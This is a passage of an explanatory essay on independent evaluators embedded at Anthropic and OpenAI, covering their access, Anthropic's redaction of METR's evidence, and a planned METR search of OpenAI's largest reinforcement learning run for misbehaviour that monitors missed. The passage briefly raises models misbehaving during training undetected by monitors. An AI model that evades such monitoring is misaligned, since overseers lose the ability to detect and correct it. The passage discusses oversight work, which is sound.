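Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement under which researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, work at the company with "employee-like access". The aim is to bring evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems closer to the company's own. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators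 working inside a company can speak directly to employees and identify blind spots, but that no standards yet exist for what they should be able to see.

METR's first published assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, not harm to the public. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect secrets from competitors.

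On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what the four organisations are allowed to access, which includes model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

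One of the planned assessments resembles the benefits agency's check. METR will look in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample what the model did and compare it with the monitoring records. This could show how much the monitors miss during training, but not what happened to someone who followed the finished product's advice.

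Evaluators have good reasons to start inside the company. Employees can explain a monitoring system in an afternoon, whereas interviewing users takes months and raises the privacy problems above. If a model is dangerous before release, evaluators also need to find out before it has users.

An evaluator could still reach users later without receiving a list of names. The company would pick accounts at random and send them an invitation written by the evaluator, and willing users would reply directly to the evaluator. The evaluator would need some way to verify that the company had picked at random. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* leave room for such a request. Transluce can ask for more access during its staff's six weeks at OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
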